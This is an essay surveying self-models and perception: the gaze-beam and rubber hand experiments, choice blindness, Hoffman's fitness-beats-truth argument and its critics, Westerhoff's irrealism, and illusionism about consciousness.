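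These findings fit the prediction, but other theories make it too. Graziano and colleagues describe the global workspace theory, which holds that a signal becomes conscious when it grows strong enough to reach systems throughout the brain, including those for memory and decisions. A cue that never reached those systems could hardly guide a new strategy, whether or not the brain had a model of its attention. Experimenters tend to hide cues by making them faint or showing another image straight afterwards, which may weaken the signal. To support attention schema theory in particular, experimenters would need to disturb people's model of their attention while leaving the cue equally strong.

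### A push from someone's gaze

The most direct evidence of a strange error in people's model of attention comes from how they model other people's attention. In *Implicit model of other people's visual attention as an invisible, force-carrying beam*, Guterstam, Kean and colleagues (2018) showed online participants a man's face looking at a paper tube on a table. Participants tilted a line to show how far the tube could lean before it fell. The 147 people in the analysis let the tube lean 0.64 degrees further towards the face than away from it, as if the man's gaze were gently holding it up. When the man was blindfolded, the difference was 0.15 degrees. The imagined force would be about a hundredth of a newton, similar to a barely noticeable breeze.

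Three smaller laboratory experiments gave a similar pattern.

| Participants | What they saw or heard | Difference in tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | The face looks at the tube | 0.67° |
| the same 25 | The face looks away | −0.26° |
| 15 | The man is looking at the tube | 0.63° |
| 15 others | The man is looking past the tube at the wall | 0.12° |
| 17 | The tube is made of heavy concrete | 0.11° |

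Nobody in the online experiment guessed what it was about, and the effect remained when the researchers excluded the few who said that something leaves the eyes during vision. Only 34 of 656 people, about 5%, expressed this belief in a questionnaire. Researchers in the 1990s had reported it in more than half of American college students, but Guterstam and colleagues could not replicate that finding. They suggest that differently worded questions may explain part of the gap.

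The researchers tested whether each condition differed from zero, but not whether the open-eyed and blindfolded faces differed from each other. When the blogger Neuroskeptic pointed this out, Guterstam replied that the researchers had predicted an effect in one condition and none in the other, so they tested each prediction separately. The statistician Andrew Gelman quoted this defence in *The issue of how to report the statistics* (2019) and rejected it. A result can be significant in one condition and not in another even if the underlying effects are similar.

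In the published figures for the online experiment, the two conditions differ by 0.49 degrees, with a margin of error of about 0.6 if they varied independently. The groups who thought the man was looking at the tube or the wall differ by about 0.5 degrees, with a margin of about 1, so either difference could be zero. The evidence is stronger for a difference between the face looking at the tube and looking away, which is 0.93 degrees with a margin of about 0.8. This suggests that the direction of the face affects people's judgements, but doesn't show that they treat attention itself as a force.

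Later experiments used the motion aftereffect, in which the rocks beside a waterfall seem to drift upwards after someone watches the water. If the brain treats gaze as something that moves from the eyes to an object, a still picture of a person looking at a tree should produce a similar effect. Renet, Randall and Guterstam (2024), in *A motion aftereffect from viewing other people's gaze*, found such an aftereffect, which disappeared when the face looked away from the object. Renet, Löfström and colleagues (2026), in *Motion aftereffects from viewing another's gaze*, then tested moving dots at five heights. On the line of sight, about 1.4% of the dots had to move in the direction of the gaze before people saw the motion as balanced between left and right. This differed significantly from zero, a moderate effect (d = 0.48, 55 people). The results at the other heights and with a blindfolded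 face did not differ significantly from zero.

But Renet and colleagues again compared each condition with zero. The figure was 0.55% on the line of sight with a blindfold, and 0.96% just above the line without one. Neither is clearly different from 1.4%. They also excluded an average of 47% of participants, mostly for doing poorly on the dot task, although they had set the criteria beforehand. The gaze-beam studies come from overlapping groups of researchers, and no independent laboratory seems to have published a replication.

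Even if the effect is real, simplification explains only part of it. Renet and colleagues suggest that the brain reuses its motion system because this is an easy way to link a person with what she is looking at. But a line from her eyes to the object would link them without any force. The brain adds a force that does not exist, perhaps as a by-product of reusing a system that evolved for moving objects. Graziano and colleagues also think that people use one kind of model for their own attention and other people's. The tilt experiments test only how people model the attention of others, so they do not establish that people have the same false model of their own.

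### The rubber hand

In the rubber hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen described in 1998, a participant looks at a rubber hand while her own hand is hidden. An experimenter strokes both hands at the same time. After a while, many people say they feel the touch on the rubber hand and the hand seems to be theirs. They also tend to judge that their real hand is closer to the rubber one than it is. The effects are usually weaker when the strokes are not synchronized.

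The standard explanation of the rubber hand illusion is that the brain combines touches seen and felt at the same moment because they nearly always have one cause. This rule works well outside the laboratory but produces an error in this unusual situation. A brain with unlimited memory might make the same error if it relied on the same rule. The participant knows that the hand is rubber, however, so the error also shows that some of what she knows does not reach the process that produces the feeling, as with a phantom limb.

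Peter Lush objected in 2020 that participants in rubber hand illusion experiments can guess what should happen. He described the procedure to people who had not been through it, and their expectations resembled the usual results, including the difference between strokes in and out of time. With colleagues including Zoltan Dienes and Anil Seth, he also found that people who respond more to hypnotic suggestion report a stronger illusion. They argued that some people can produce a real experience to fit what a situation seems to demand, and did not accuse participants of lying.

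Henrik Ehrsson and colleagues reanalysed the data on suggestibility in 2022. They found that suggestible people gave higher ratings whether or not the strokes were in time, and that suggestibility was only weakly related to the difference in ratings between the two conditions. They concluded that this difference reflects how the brain combines sight and touch. Lush and Seth replied that subtracting one condition from the other does not remove the effect of expectations, because people expect different things in each.

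Smaller changes in timing are more useful here, since participants are unlikely to have detailed expectations about them. Marie Chancel, Ehrsson and Wei Ji Ma varied the delay between the seen and felt strokes by fractions of a second and sometimes made the view noisier. At a given delay, people were more likely to accept the rubber hand when the view was noisy, as they should be if the brain weighs the chance that both touches have one cause. Expectation probably raises many people's ratings, but it does not explain this pattern well, because participants seem to have had little reason to expect it.

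### Reasons for a choice nobody made

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials he used sleight of hand to hand over the other one. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

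A man who says he chose a woman for her earrings, when the woman he chose wore none, must be wrong about his reason. This doesn't show that people are always wrong about their reasons, since they may easily give the true ones when nobody has swapped the photographs. But the researchers found the explanations for real and swapped choices surprisingly similar, and the participants evidently could not tell the two kinds of explanation apart. Some participants may also have forgotten a face they had seen only briefly, or trusted the experimenter more than their memory.

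Simplification could explain the error. Few people need to justify a preference between two strangers' faces, so a brain might keep the outcome of the choice, discard how it came about, and invent a plausible reason if someone asks. The experiment does not distinguish this from the possibility that the brain never had access to the reasons.

The invented reasons can have lasting effects. In a later study by the same group, participants who had accepted a swapped photograph were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected when they saw the pair again. As with the self-predicting networks, a false description changed the system it described and so became somewhat more accurate.

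### Testing whether an error saves anything

None of these experiments takes both of the steps needed to show that simplification explains an error. Researchers would first have to work out which mistakes the best possible predictor with the same limits would make, and check that the system makes those particular mistakes. They would then have to show that correcting the mistakes worsens performance elsewhere.

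Saxena and colleagues' network would be a convenient starting point because its number of codes limits how much it can record about its attention. Researchers could identify which attention states share a code and compare these groupings with those the information bottleneck method gives for the same task. They could then force the network to distinguish two states it had treated as the same, without giving it more codes. If its accuracy fell, the original error would have been helping the network's accuracy. If its accuracy did not fall, the error would more likely be an accident of design or training.

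Nobody can add codes to a person's brain, but people can learn to describe themselves differently. If a woman came to think of her attention as a competition among signals, even in unguarded moments, and could still control it as well as before, she would not need whatever her earlier impression of a non-physical grasp on things had saved her.

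## Whether a useful model must match a world outside it

If a brain can control its attention with a false picture of that attention, perhaps it doesn't need accurate pictures of anything else either. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman holds this view. His interface theory of perception, which Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) tested with evolutionary games, compares what people see with the icons on a computer screen. A user can open or delete a file by moving a blue rectangle, although the machine contains no blue rectangle. The icon is useful partly because it hides the circuits. Hoffman holds that lions, tables and even space and time are icons too. In *Objects of consciousness*, Hoffman and Prakash (2014) write that something in the world makes a person see a lion but almost surely does not resemble one. In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), Hoffman advises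 people to take their perceptions seriously enough to avoid cliffs and snakes, but not to take them literally.

Some animals clearly manage with very little knowledge of the world. The science writer Michael Shermer (2015) describes male jewel beetles that mount discarded beer bottles, which are big, brown, shiny and dimpled like the females, and persist until they die. A male can follow his rule for finding a mate without knowing what a female is. But the rule worked for so long only because nearly everything that fitted it was a female before there were bottles.

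### A frog choosing a pool

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, explain Hoffman's theory with a frog whose eggs hatch only in water that is neither too fresh nor too salty. Suppose there are eleven levels of salt, all equally common, and that the payoffs for laying eggs, from the freshest pool to the saltiest, are

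0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2, 0

The frog has to choose between two pools with different levels, and its senses can give only one of two signals for each pool. If both pools give the same signal, it picks at random.

One frog perceives the amount of salt. It gets one signal for levels 1 to 6, where the average score is 11, and the other for levels 7 to 11, where the average is 9.2. Over all possible pairs of pools it averages 10.7, barely better than the 10.2 it would get by guessing. Dividing the scale between levels 3 and 4, the best place, would raise its average to 12.0.

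Another frog perceives the payoff. It gets a "good" signal for salt levels 4 to 8 and a "bad" signal for the rest. Its payoff averages 13.9, compared with 14.9 for a frog that knew every payoff exactly. The second frog can't tell the freshest pool from the saltiest, but it doesn't need to if it only wants to lay eggs.

The result depends on the frog having only two signals. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) examines all 15 ways of grouping four equally likely states. For one task, a grouping that keeps one bit of information gives the right answer every time, while another that keeps 1.5 bits gives it only 75% of the time. But adding distinctions to a grouping never lowers its best possible score, unless the distinctions themselves are penalized. Perceiving payoff therefore beats perceiving amount only when perceiving both is impossible or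 would use too many of the animal's resources.

### The theorem

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues argue more generally by comparing two strategies that receive the same signals. An animal using the "Truth" strategy finds the most probable state of the world behind each signal, then chooses the signal for which that state has the highest payoff. A "Fitness-only" animal averages the payoffs of all the states that could have caused each signal, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the signal with the highest average.

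In their example, three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3 points. The 20-point food makes up a seventh of what is available, and the other two make up three sevenths each. The 4-point food usually gives off one smell, and the other two usually give off another. The Truth animal takes the first smell to mean the 4-point food and the second to mean the 3-point food, so it chooses the first, which is worth 5 points on average. The second smell is worth 6.6 points on average because it sometimes comes from the 20-point food, so the Fitness-only animal chooses it and does better.

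The theorem concerns payoffs and prior probabilities picked at random from all the possible ones. If an animal can distinguish n signals, the probability that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction is at least

(n − 3) / (n − 1)

This is 0.8 for 11 signals and 0.98 for 101. The proof treats every pairing of the signals the two strategies choose as equally likely. That is doubtful, because a signal's most probable cause also contributes to its average payoff, which should make the strategies choose the same signal more often. If each signal has only one possible cause, they always choose the same signal.

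A bigger problem with the interpretation is that the Fitness-only animal uses more information about the world than the Truth animal. To calculate its averages, it must use the probability of each food given each smell, whereas the Truth animal discards everything except its best guess. Similarly, a doctor may think that a headache is probably harmless and still order a scan, because missing a bleed would be so dangerous. She is at least as interested in the truth as a doctor who sends the patient home. The theorem shows that an animal benefits from keeping track of uncertainty, which is compatible with perceiving the world accurately.

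Prakash and colleagues reply that they put the strategies in the same framework only to compare them. They hold that perception takes place among representations that natural selection has shaped, and is not an inference about an objective world. The theorem does not establish this, since both of its strategies infer states of the world.

### More than one goal

The frog also has to eat. Berke and colleagues suppose that it feeds on fly larvae and that the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. Say the payoff for feeding falls in equal steps from 20 at the freshest level to 0 at the saltiest. The frogs keep their existing signals, but each learns which signal to prefer for each purpose.

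| | Average payoff for laying | Average payoff for feeding |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Perceiving the payoff for eggs | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| Perceiving the amount of salt | 10.7 | 13.0 |

A frog that perceives only whether a pool is good for eggs does no better than guessing when it is hungry. If the frogs feed at least 10% more often than they lay, the frog that perceives the amount does better overall.

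Berke and colleagues tested this idea with simulated evolution. Each of 1,000 agents had a fixed rule that assigned one of two colours to each of eleven amounts. In every generation the agents made 100 choices, knowing the current payoffs and picking the colour with the higher expected payoff. Agents that earned more had more offspring, whose rules sometimes mutated. The researchers called a rule veridical, or accurate, if it preserved the order of the amounts, so that each colour covered one unbroken stretch. About 99% of the rules in the starting populations were inaccurate.

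With a single set of payoffs, an accurate rule was the most common one after 1,500 generations in only 8% of simulations, much as Hoffman's group had found. That share rose to 12% with five sets, to more than half with 200, and to 97% with 2,000. How much the payoffs differed also mattered. When agents had only two tasks, accurate rules won in 91% of simulations if the payoff curves overlapped by about half, and in all of them if the curves overlapped by only about a tenth.

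The simulations assume that what an agent perceives does not change with its goal. If pools looked different to a frog when it was hungry, it could have one interface for feeding and another for laying eggs. Berke and colleagues point out that visual illusions persist after people learn about them, which suggests that perception is fairly inflexible, but they accept that this is controversial. "Accurate" also means little here, because a rule can preserve the order of eleven amounts of salt without revealing what salt is.

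Prakash and colleagues had already considered the objection that payoffs change. They answered that at any moment both strategies face the same payoffs, so the comparison comes out the same way. But in their theorem both strategies receive the same signals, while the simulations examine which signals will evolve. Hoffman and Manish Singh had written in 2012 that the effect of several payoff functions would remain an open question until someone modelled it.

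The philosopher Manolo Martínez argued in 2019 that usefulness can push representations towards truth even when an animal has only one goal, if it has to combine several sources of information. Suppose the frog can also sense whether the season will be dry. In a dry spring the pools will shrink and become saltier, so the best pool today is slightly too fresh. In a wet spring the best pool is slightly too salty. The frog's sense of salt therefore has to pass on the amount of salt, rather than just label a pool good or bad, so that the frog can combine it with what it knows about the weather.

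Control creates a similar need. Prakash and colleagues expect payoffs to peak at intermediate amounts because organisms have to keep water, salt and oxygen within limits. But an organism that regulates something has to know whether there is too much of it or too little, because these call for opposite responses. A thermostat that measured only how far the temperature was from its setting, and not in which direction, could not control a heater properly. Perceiving only payoff can be enough for an animal choosing among pools, but not for one that has to correct its own salt level. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) similarly argues that although some tasks allow short cuts, seeing where things are in space requires an accurate internal model.

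If this is right, self-models should be accurate in some respects and not in others. A model of the body serves many purposes, so it should match the body's real proportions fairly well. The idea of an inner decider has fewer uses, mainly explaining and judging what people do, so it could be much less accurate and still useful. This is a conjecture, since nobody has compared the two in this way.

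### Would payoffs ever mirror the world?

Hoffman's group has another argument, which does not depend on best guesses. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) ask whether the structures people perceive also exist in the world. According to *Idealist Implications of Contemporary Science*, they considered several kinds of structure, including order and certain symmetries, and concluded that payoffs would almost never mirror them. For example, eleven amounts with eleven different payoffs can be ranked by payoff in 39,916,800 ways, and in only two of these do the payoffs steadily rise or steadily fall with the amount. *Interfacing consciousness* concludes more generally that when someone sees an apple, the probability that an apple exists independently of any observer is "almost certainly zero".

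This treats every assignment of payoffs as equally likely, but a small change in a pool's saltiness usually changes its effect on eggs only slightly. Berke and colleagues note that if neighbouring amounts had unrelated payoffs, an animal would gain nothing by perceiving the amount. So the payoffs that matter to evolution are not a random sample. An animal can also benefit from knowing the amount even when payoffs don't rise and fall with it, as the frog's two tasks show.

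Critics also object that Hoffman's argument undermines itself. The evidence for evolution comes from fossils, animals and genes, which people find in space and time. If perception does not reveal such things, that evidence seems worthless. *Fusions of Consciousness*, by Hoffman and two colleagues, answers that the mathematics of evolution itself contradicts the idea that seeing the truth makes an organism fitter. Hoffman relies on an abstract version of evolutionary theory, sometimes called universal Darwinism, which makes no reference to organisms or space and covers anything that copies itself with variation and selection. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) also makes its result conditional on the assumption that perception involves inferring states of the objective world.

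Assuming an opponent's theory to show that it leads to trouble is legitimate, but this shows at most that something in the theory is wrong. It does not establish that space is an icon. The abstract version of evolution also does not specify which payoffs real animals face, so it cannot support claims about human perception without evidence from biology.

Realists have a similar difficulty. Some argue that human senses must be reliable because people with unreliable ones would have died out. Zahavi objects that this argument is circular, because people can know about evolution only if their senses are reliable.

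### Is the brain part of the hallucination?

Seth's phrase "controlled hallucination" means that perception is the brain's best guess, which incoming signals keep in check. In 2026 two philosophers debated the bolder slogan that reality itself is a controlled hallucination. Thompson, in *Reality is not a controlled hallucination*, accepts that predictive processing can provide testable models of what the brain contributes to perception, but he rejects the claim that a person experiences only the content of a model in the brain. Brains are part of reality, so if brains hallucinate reality, then brains and the theory about them are also part of the hallucination.

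Thompson also argues that perceiving is something a whole animal does in relation to its surroundings. He says that locating it in the brain is like thinking that flying happens inside a bird's wings.

The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz thought that sensations are signs of their external causes and resemble them no more than a word resembles what it names. He took this to confirm Kant's view that people know things only as they appear, not as they are in themselves. Zahavi (2018), in *Brain, Mind, World*, shows that Helmholtz's successors had already run into a problem about the brain. Friedrich Albert Lange at first agreed with Helmholtz, but then pointed out that people also know about eyes, nerves and brains only through their senses, so by Helmholtz's reasoning these too are only signs of something unknown. Ernst Mach later dropped the unknown things altogether and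 kept only complexes of sensations.

Zahavi thinks neuroscientists and philosophers who call the experienced world a construct of the brain face a dilemma. If the brain is part of the construct, they are explaining representations by appealing to a representation. If it is not, they have to say why the brain is exempt when tables and oranges are not. He is criticizing one interpretation of predictive processing, not the theory as a whole.

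The charge of circularity can be answered. A camera can photograph itself in a mirror, and the photograph depicts the camera even though the camera is not made of pixels. In the same way, a surgeon's perception of a brain can be a construct even if the brain is not. Zahavi would ask how anyone knows that the brain resembles the surgeon's perception of it. A realist can reply that scans, surgery and electrodes give results that agree, and that a real brain best explains why. But similar evidence supports the existence of real tables, so someone who gives this reply can't also treat the brain as real and the table as a mere construct. Metzinger, whom Zahavi quotes, writes that the evening sky is colourless. That may be true, but he can't extend the point to everything except physics and brains without explaining how scientists can know about anything outside their own models.

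Zahavi prefers the view of Edmund Husserl, who denied that there is a second world hidden behind the one people experience. For Husserl, the thing a physicist weighs and melts is the same thing she sees and holds, and physics gives a more exact description of it.

Westerhoff, in *"Reality is a controlled hallucination" is not incoherent*, defends the slogan against Thompson by accepting that the brain is part of the model. He separates two problems. The first is how the brain could exist before it produced the model that contains it. The second is why anyone should trust knowledge about the brain if that knowledge belongs to a fantasy. In his view, both problems come from assuming that neuroscience describes a brain outside the model. He proposes treating theories as models for intervening in the world instead of as descriptions of it.

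An anaesthetist can use a theory of the brain to work out which drug will make a patient unconscious. The theory is good if the drug works, whether or not brain cells exist outside all models. But she also has to describe correctly whether the patient is unconscious, so she can't treat every statement as only a tool. Westerhoff can accept that her description is true if the patient is also part of the model. His reply to Thompson is therefore coherent only if the idea of a model with nothing outside it makes sense.

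### Irrealism

Westerhoff tried to make sense of this in a 2020 book. Aitken (2022), in *An Appearance–Reality Distinction in an Unreal World*, calls Madhyamaka the book's "silent partner" because Westerhoff argues for Madhyamaka conclusions using only contemporary philosophy and science. He draws on Hoffman, Hohwy and Metzinger for the claim that people live in a world their brains represent. He counts the brain as part of that represented world, just as Candrakīrti refused to exempt the mind, so no unconstructed base remains.

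Westerhoff says that people can talk about a world behind their representations, but that this world is itself part of what they represent. He does not conclude that nothing exists, since that too would be a claim about how things are beyond all representation.

In *The non-existence of the real world*, Westerhoff (2022) replies to several critics, including Nilanjan Das. Das points out that nothing in predictive processing prevents people from knowing about the hidden causes of their signals, and that a good generative model might reproduce the structure of those causes. For example, the passenger who woke at "Park" worked out where she was.

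Westerhoff answers that the theory works just as well without real hidden causes. A brain needs only to reduce its errors, and a theory without an inaccessible world is simpler. He also asks how anyone could think about the link between a model and what lies outside it. The link would have to be inside the model for people to think about it, but it would also have to extend outside the model to reach the causes.

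Das replies that realism has its own advantage, because it preserves the truth of ordinary appearances, which people may trust unless they have evidence against them. Westerhoff says science has supplied plenty of such evidence. People seem to see real colours in things and equal detail across their whole field of vision, and they are wrong about both. These examples support him less than he suggests, because scientists discovered the errors by relying on other observations, and an error about colour does not show that there is no surface there.

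Das also allows that perception might represent the world accurately even if it evolved to serve an animal's needs. Westerhoff compares this hope to planning one's finances around a lottery win, and cites the calculation by Hoffman's group that payoffs hardly ever mirror the world's structure. But that calculation assumes random payoffs. If accurate perception helps animals with many goals, accuracy is much less of a coincidence.

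A realist can also appeal to successful predictions. Le Verrier, who was wrong about Vulcan, had earlier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict where Neptune would be, and astronomers found it close to that position in 1846. The obvious explanation is that Neptune was already there. Westerhoff can agree that Neptune was there before anyone saw it, as part of the world that people represent, but he asks what a world beyond representation explains that a represented world does not. The realist can answer that a represented Neptune explains the discovery only if it behaves exactly as a real one would, and that it is simpler to say there is a real one. Each side thinks its own view is simpler because Westerhoff counts kinds of entity, while the realist counts the coincidences that a theory leaves unexplained.

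### A brain that depends on what it represents

Aitken asks what the brain depends on if it is not a foundation. Westerhoff replies that it depends on its parts, which depend on smaller parts, down to particles. The particles, he says, depend on the brain because everything in the represented world does. He compares this circle to M. C. Escher's *Print Gallery*, in which a man looks at a picture of a town that contains the gallery where he is standing.

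Even if such a circle is consistent, the word "depends" seems to change meaning partway through. Cutting a patient's optic nerve causes blindness, but the nerve is unaffected if the patient stops believing in nerves. Experience depends causally on the brain, while the brain depends on experience, if at all, only in the sense that people need concepts to pick it out. Someone who accepts only this conceptual dependence of the brain on experience does not have to say that the brain produces itself. Westerhoff would add that the surgeon and the nerve are also part of the represented world, but the two kinds of dependence still differ within that world.

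Aitken also notes that Westerhoff relies on unconscious processes, which nobody experiences, and suspects that this lets an external world in "through the backdoor". Westerhoff compares these processes to subatomic particles, which never appear to anyone but which people postulate to explain what does appear. This is a fair answer if "appearance" includes everything in a successful theory. It also brings his view closer to ordinary realism about science, because he now accepts particles, nerves and distant galaxies, and denies only that they exist independently of all representation.

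Her other worry is that the irrealist is alone, because she has a first-person view of her own represented world and the other people in it are only representations. Westerhoff says that other people certainly exist within the world as she represents it. He considers the question of whether they are also real "from the inside" either meaningless or impossible to settle if no behaviour could count as an answer. Many people will find this unsatisfying, because the question of whether a friend feels pain seems to have an answer even if nobody else can check it.

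Coseru, a third critic, raised the enactive alternative, which Thompson also favours, that perception is an engagement with the world. Westerhoff replies that this assumes realism if "the world" means something independent of minds, but that he can accept it if "the world" means the represented one. He likewise distinguishes hallucinated water from real water by how each relates to other experiences, such as whether the drinker is still thirsty afterwards.

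### The sun before there was anyone to see it

If everything depends on concepts, as many interpreters take Madhyamaka to hold, it is hard to see how anything could have happened before anyone had concepts. Quentin Meillassoux puts the problem as a yes-or-no question about whether the Earth formed 4.56 billion years ago. In a Paris bar in 1951, the philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that there was a sun before there were human beings, while Georges Bataille, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the physicist Georges Ambrosino said there was not. James, in *Madhyamaka, Metaphysical Realism and the Possibility of an Ancestral World*, imagines a Mādhyamika joining them.

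A Mādhyamika can say, as a matter of conventional truth, that the Earth formed before anyone had concepts, even though people need concepts to say so. James compares this position with Kant's. Kant proposed that the solar system condensed from a cloud of particles, and later held that time and causation belong to the way people experience things. James sees nothing in Kant's later philosophy that required him to withdraw the proposal.

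John Nolt defends realism by arguing that the cosmos had a structure before people existed, when it was still possible that they never would, so the structure does not depend on them. An irrealist can accept every step as a statement within the represented world, just as a novel can describe events from before its narrator was born. But then the claim that particles depend on brains cannot mean that brains cause particles to exist, because in the world as science represents it, stars existed long before brains.

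James also considers a bolder reply, based on Nāgārjuna's discussion of time. On this argument, the present depends on the past, and nothing can depend on what does not exist. When the present exists, the past does not, so there can be no present either, and no early Earth for realists to appeal to. James expects this argument to be hard to defend. A woman's existence can depend on a great-grandmother who died before she was born, so causes need not exist at the same time as their effects. Some philosophers hold that past events exist as much as present ones.

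### What an experiment could settle

Experiments can test whether animals perceive only payoffs. Researchers could train rats on a drink that is most rewarding at a middling strength, then check whether their brain activity differs between a weak drink and a strong one that they like equally well. Researchers could then reward only the weak drink. If the rats quickly came to prefer every weak mixture to every strong one, they had probably kept track of strength all along. Researchers could also compare these rats with others that had needed to judge strength for several purposes, and repeat the experiment with artificial agents whose whole history they controlled. Everyday experience already counts against the strictest version of interface theory, since a shower can be equally unpleasant when it is too hot or too cold, and people can still tell which it is.

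No experiment of this kind can show whether anything lies behind all representation, because a realist and an irrealist will expect the same readings. To find out what the rats have kept track of, a researcher needs her own measurement of the drink, and she has to perceive the instrument to read it. If the rats' behaviour matches the reading, a realist will say that the rats and the instrument have detected a real difference in the drink, while an irrealist will say that two parts of the represented world fit together.

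## Whether experience itself is part of the construction

Realists and irrealists disagree about what lies behind experience, but most of them assume that people have experiences. A woman in a dentist's chair may be wrong about which tooth is causing her pain. If the self-model theorists are right, she is also wrong to think that an inner owner has the pain. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think she is wrong even about the pain itself, at least as she would describe it, though that seems much harder to be wrong about.

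Someone can deny that pain has an inner owner without doubting the pain itself, as Vasubandhu did. Metzinger's explanation of the feeling of being someone also starts from a system that is already conscious. If nobody owns the pain, "this pain is mine" needs reinterpreting, but the tooth can still hurt. The claim that the hurting is also a construct needs a separate argument about experience. Conversely, someone could doubt the usual description of pain and still believe in selves, for example by identifying the self with the organism.

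### From a model of attention to a report of awareness

Graziano's argument is about how people come to say that they are conscious. *Consciousness and the attention schema* (Graziano, 2020) uses the example of someone looking at a hamburger to distinguish what the brain has, what it models, what the person thinks based on those models, and what she then says.

1. A person can report by introspection only what her brain has information about. Blood flows through her brain in a complicated, changing pattern, but she can't sense it, because her brain apparently has no model of it.
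2. Her visual system builds a model of the hamburger, and attention strengthens that model.
3. Her attention schema models that attention.
4. Some of this information reaches the systems she thinks with, along with information about herself. Together it amounts to "I am aware of the hamburger", and the model of attention supplies the "am aware of".
5. If someone asks what her awareness is made of, the schema supplies no physical details. Like Graziano's imaginary robot, she describes something without physical properties.
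6. She has no information that this description comes from a simplified model, so she is sincere, and she will probably disagree with anyone who tells her so.

Graziano then supposes that people do have some kind of consciousness. Even then, they would talk about it only because their brains contained information about it. Since a brain can't model anything in full detail, that information would be simpler than the consciousness it described. He concludes that the consciousness people think they have must differ from whatever they actually have.

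This is a good reason not to treat introspection as infallible, but it does not show that people are badly wrong. A woman with her eyes closed knows where her arm is only through a simplified model, but the arm is real. Graziano agrees that the model of awareness represents something real, which he takes to be attention. A philosopher could accept that people report their experiences through a model and say that the model represents experience.

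### Why people think consciousness is a problem

*The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, starts from what he calls the hard problem, which is to explain why physical processes in a brain come with experience at all. The meta-problem is to explain why people think there is a hard problem, and why they say things like "it is hard to see how consciousness could be physical". Saying this is behaviour, so brain mechanisms should explain it whether or not consciousness is real. Graziano's six steps are one attempt at such an explanation.

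Chalmers thinks that attempts of this kind leave a gap, in Graziano's case at the fifth step. Lacking information that something is physical is different from thinking that it is not physical. David Armstrong likened confusing the two to a stage illusion in which a cloth hides a woman's head and she appears to have none. But a woman standing behind a tall man does not look headless, even though her head is hidden. Most people do not know how their computers work, yet they do not conclude that computers are made of something non-physical.

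People can't observe the brain processes behind their beliefs either, but few find the belief that Canberra is in Australia as mysterious as pain. Graziano says that the model of attention adds the same sense of experience to everything a person is aware of, including the thought that two plus two is four. That makes it hard to explain with the model alone why pain seems so much more mysterious than such a thought.

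Chalmers (2018) suggests that people feel directly acquainted with their experiences in a way that they do not with their beliefs. An experience seems simply present, with its whole nature open to view. This would explain why people are so sure that they have experiences and why they doubt that an experience could be identical to anything physical. He admits that this sense of acquaintance still needs explaining.

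### Illusionism

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares theories of consciousness to ways of explaining a man who seems to move objects with his mind. An observer could posit new psychic forces, attribute the movement to a known force such as electromagnetism, or look for a trick. Most theories of consciousness resemble one of the first two approaches, because they accept that experiences have phenomenal properties, such as the way a toothache feels, and try to explain them. Illusionists take the third approach, holding that experiences have no phenomenal properties and that introspection misrepresents complicated physical states as having them.

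Frankish illustrates this with an object made by the psychologist Richard Gregory, which looks unremarkable except from one angle, where it appears to be a solid triangle that could not exist in three dimensions. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposes that some brain states are similar, in that they seem to have extraordinary properties only to the person who introspects them.

On a milder view, the feel of a toothache is real, but people are wrong to think it private or impossible to describe. Frankish calls this weak illusionism and doubts that it is stable. Once everything puzzling about the feel is taken away, he cannot see what is left except a physical state that makes people judge that they have a feel. By this standard, Graziano's theory is strong illusionism, even though he prefers another name, because he describes attention as a competition among signals with no feel of its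 own.

Frankish denies one account of what conscious states such as toothaches are like. He does not deny that people have toothaches, or that a toothache is a conscious state in a broad sense. In 2024 he noted that some critics still take illusionists to be denying consciousness itself.

### Can a toothache be an illusion?

Illusions seem to depend on an experience that misleads someone about something else, such as a line or a patch of water. An amputee, for example, can feel a hand that no longer exists, and without that feeling there would be no illusion. If the experience is itself the illusion, there seems to be nothing left to mislead anyone. The philosopher John Searle, whom Frankish quotes, wrote that for consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". Pain is an example, since a tooth that seems to hurt does hurt.

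The objection partly relies on the idea that if something seems to be so, it must seem so to someone. Like Metzinger, Frankish answers that the organism is what is mistaken. Once the brain has represented a toothache, many simple systems can react to that representation. One tenses the jaw, another stores a memory and another produces a complaint, and none of this requires an inner observer or owner. A critic can still say that the organism must feel something to be deceived.

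Frankish replies that "seems" is ambiguous. "My tooth seems to hurt" can mean that the patient has a feeling just like a toothache, in which case she has a toothache. It can also mean that her brain represents her as having such a feeling, so that she believes she has it, complains and wants it to stop. A brain could represent a feeling that does not occur, just as a transit map can show an interchange that does not exist.

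Chalmers is not an illusionist, but in an early draft of his paper he uses an example from vision to defend illusionism against the charge of incoherence. People wrongly think they see equal detail across their whole field of vision. They may simply judge that there is detail at the edges, without experiencing it. Illusionists say the same about every experience. The example shows that people can misjudge their own experience without a further experience misleading them. But it gives little reason to extend the claim to every experience, since people who overestimate the detail still see something.

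In the draft, Chalmers argues that illusionism is coherent but false, because people sometimes feel pain and nobody would if strong illusionism were true. The illusionist can answer that the theory predicts people will find their pain undeniable. Chalmers replies that his evidence is the pain itself, not that he finds it undeniable. Neither side can then persuade the other without an assumption the other rejects.

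A realist about experience has to assume that a person's access to her pain is more than a representation that could be mistaken. Frankish objects that she must still represent the pain in order to think about it, remember it or tell the dentist, and any of these representations could be wrong. Even if direct acquaintance made her certain of the pain, then, what she thinks and says about it would not share that certainty. Chalmers can reply that the pain itself justifies her belief, however the belief came about.

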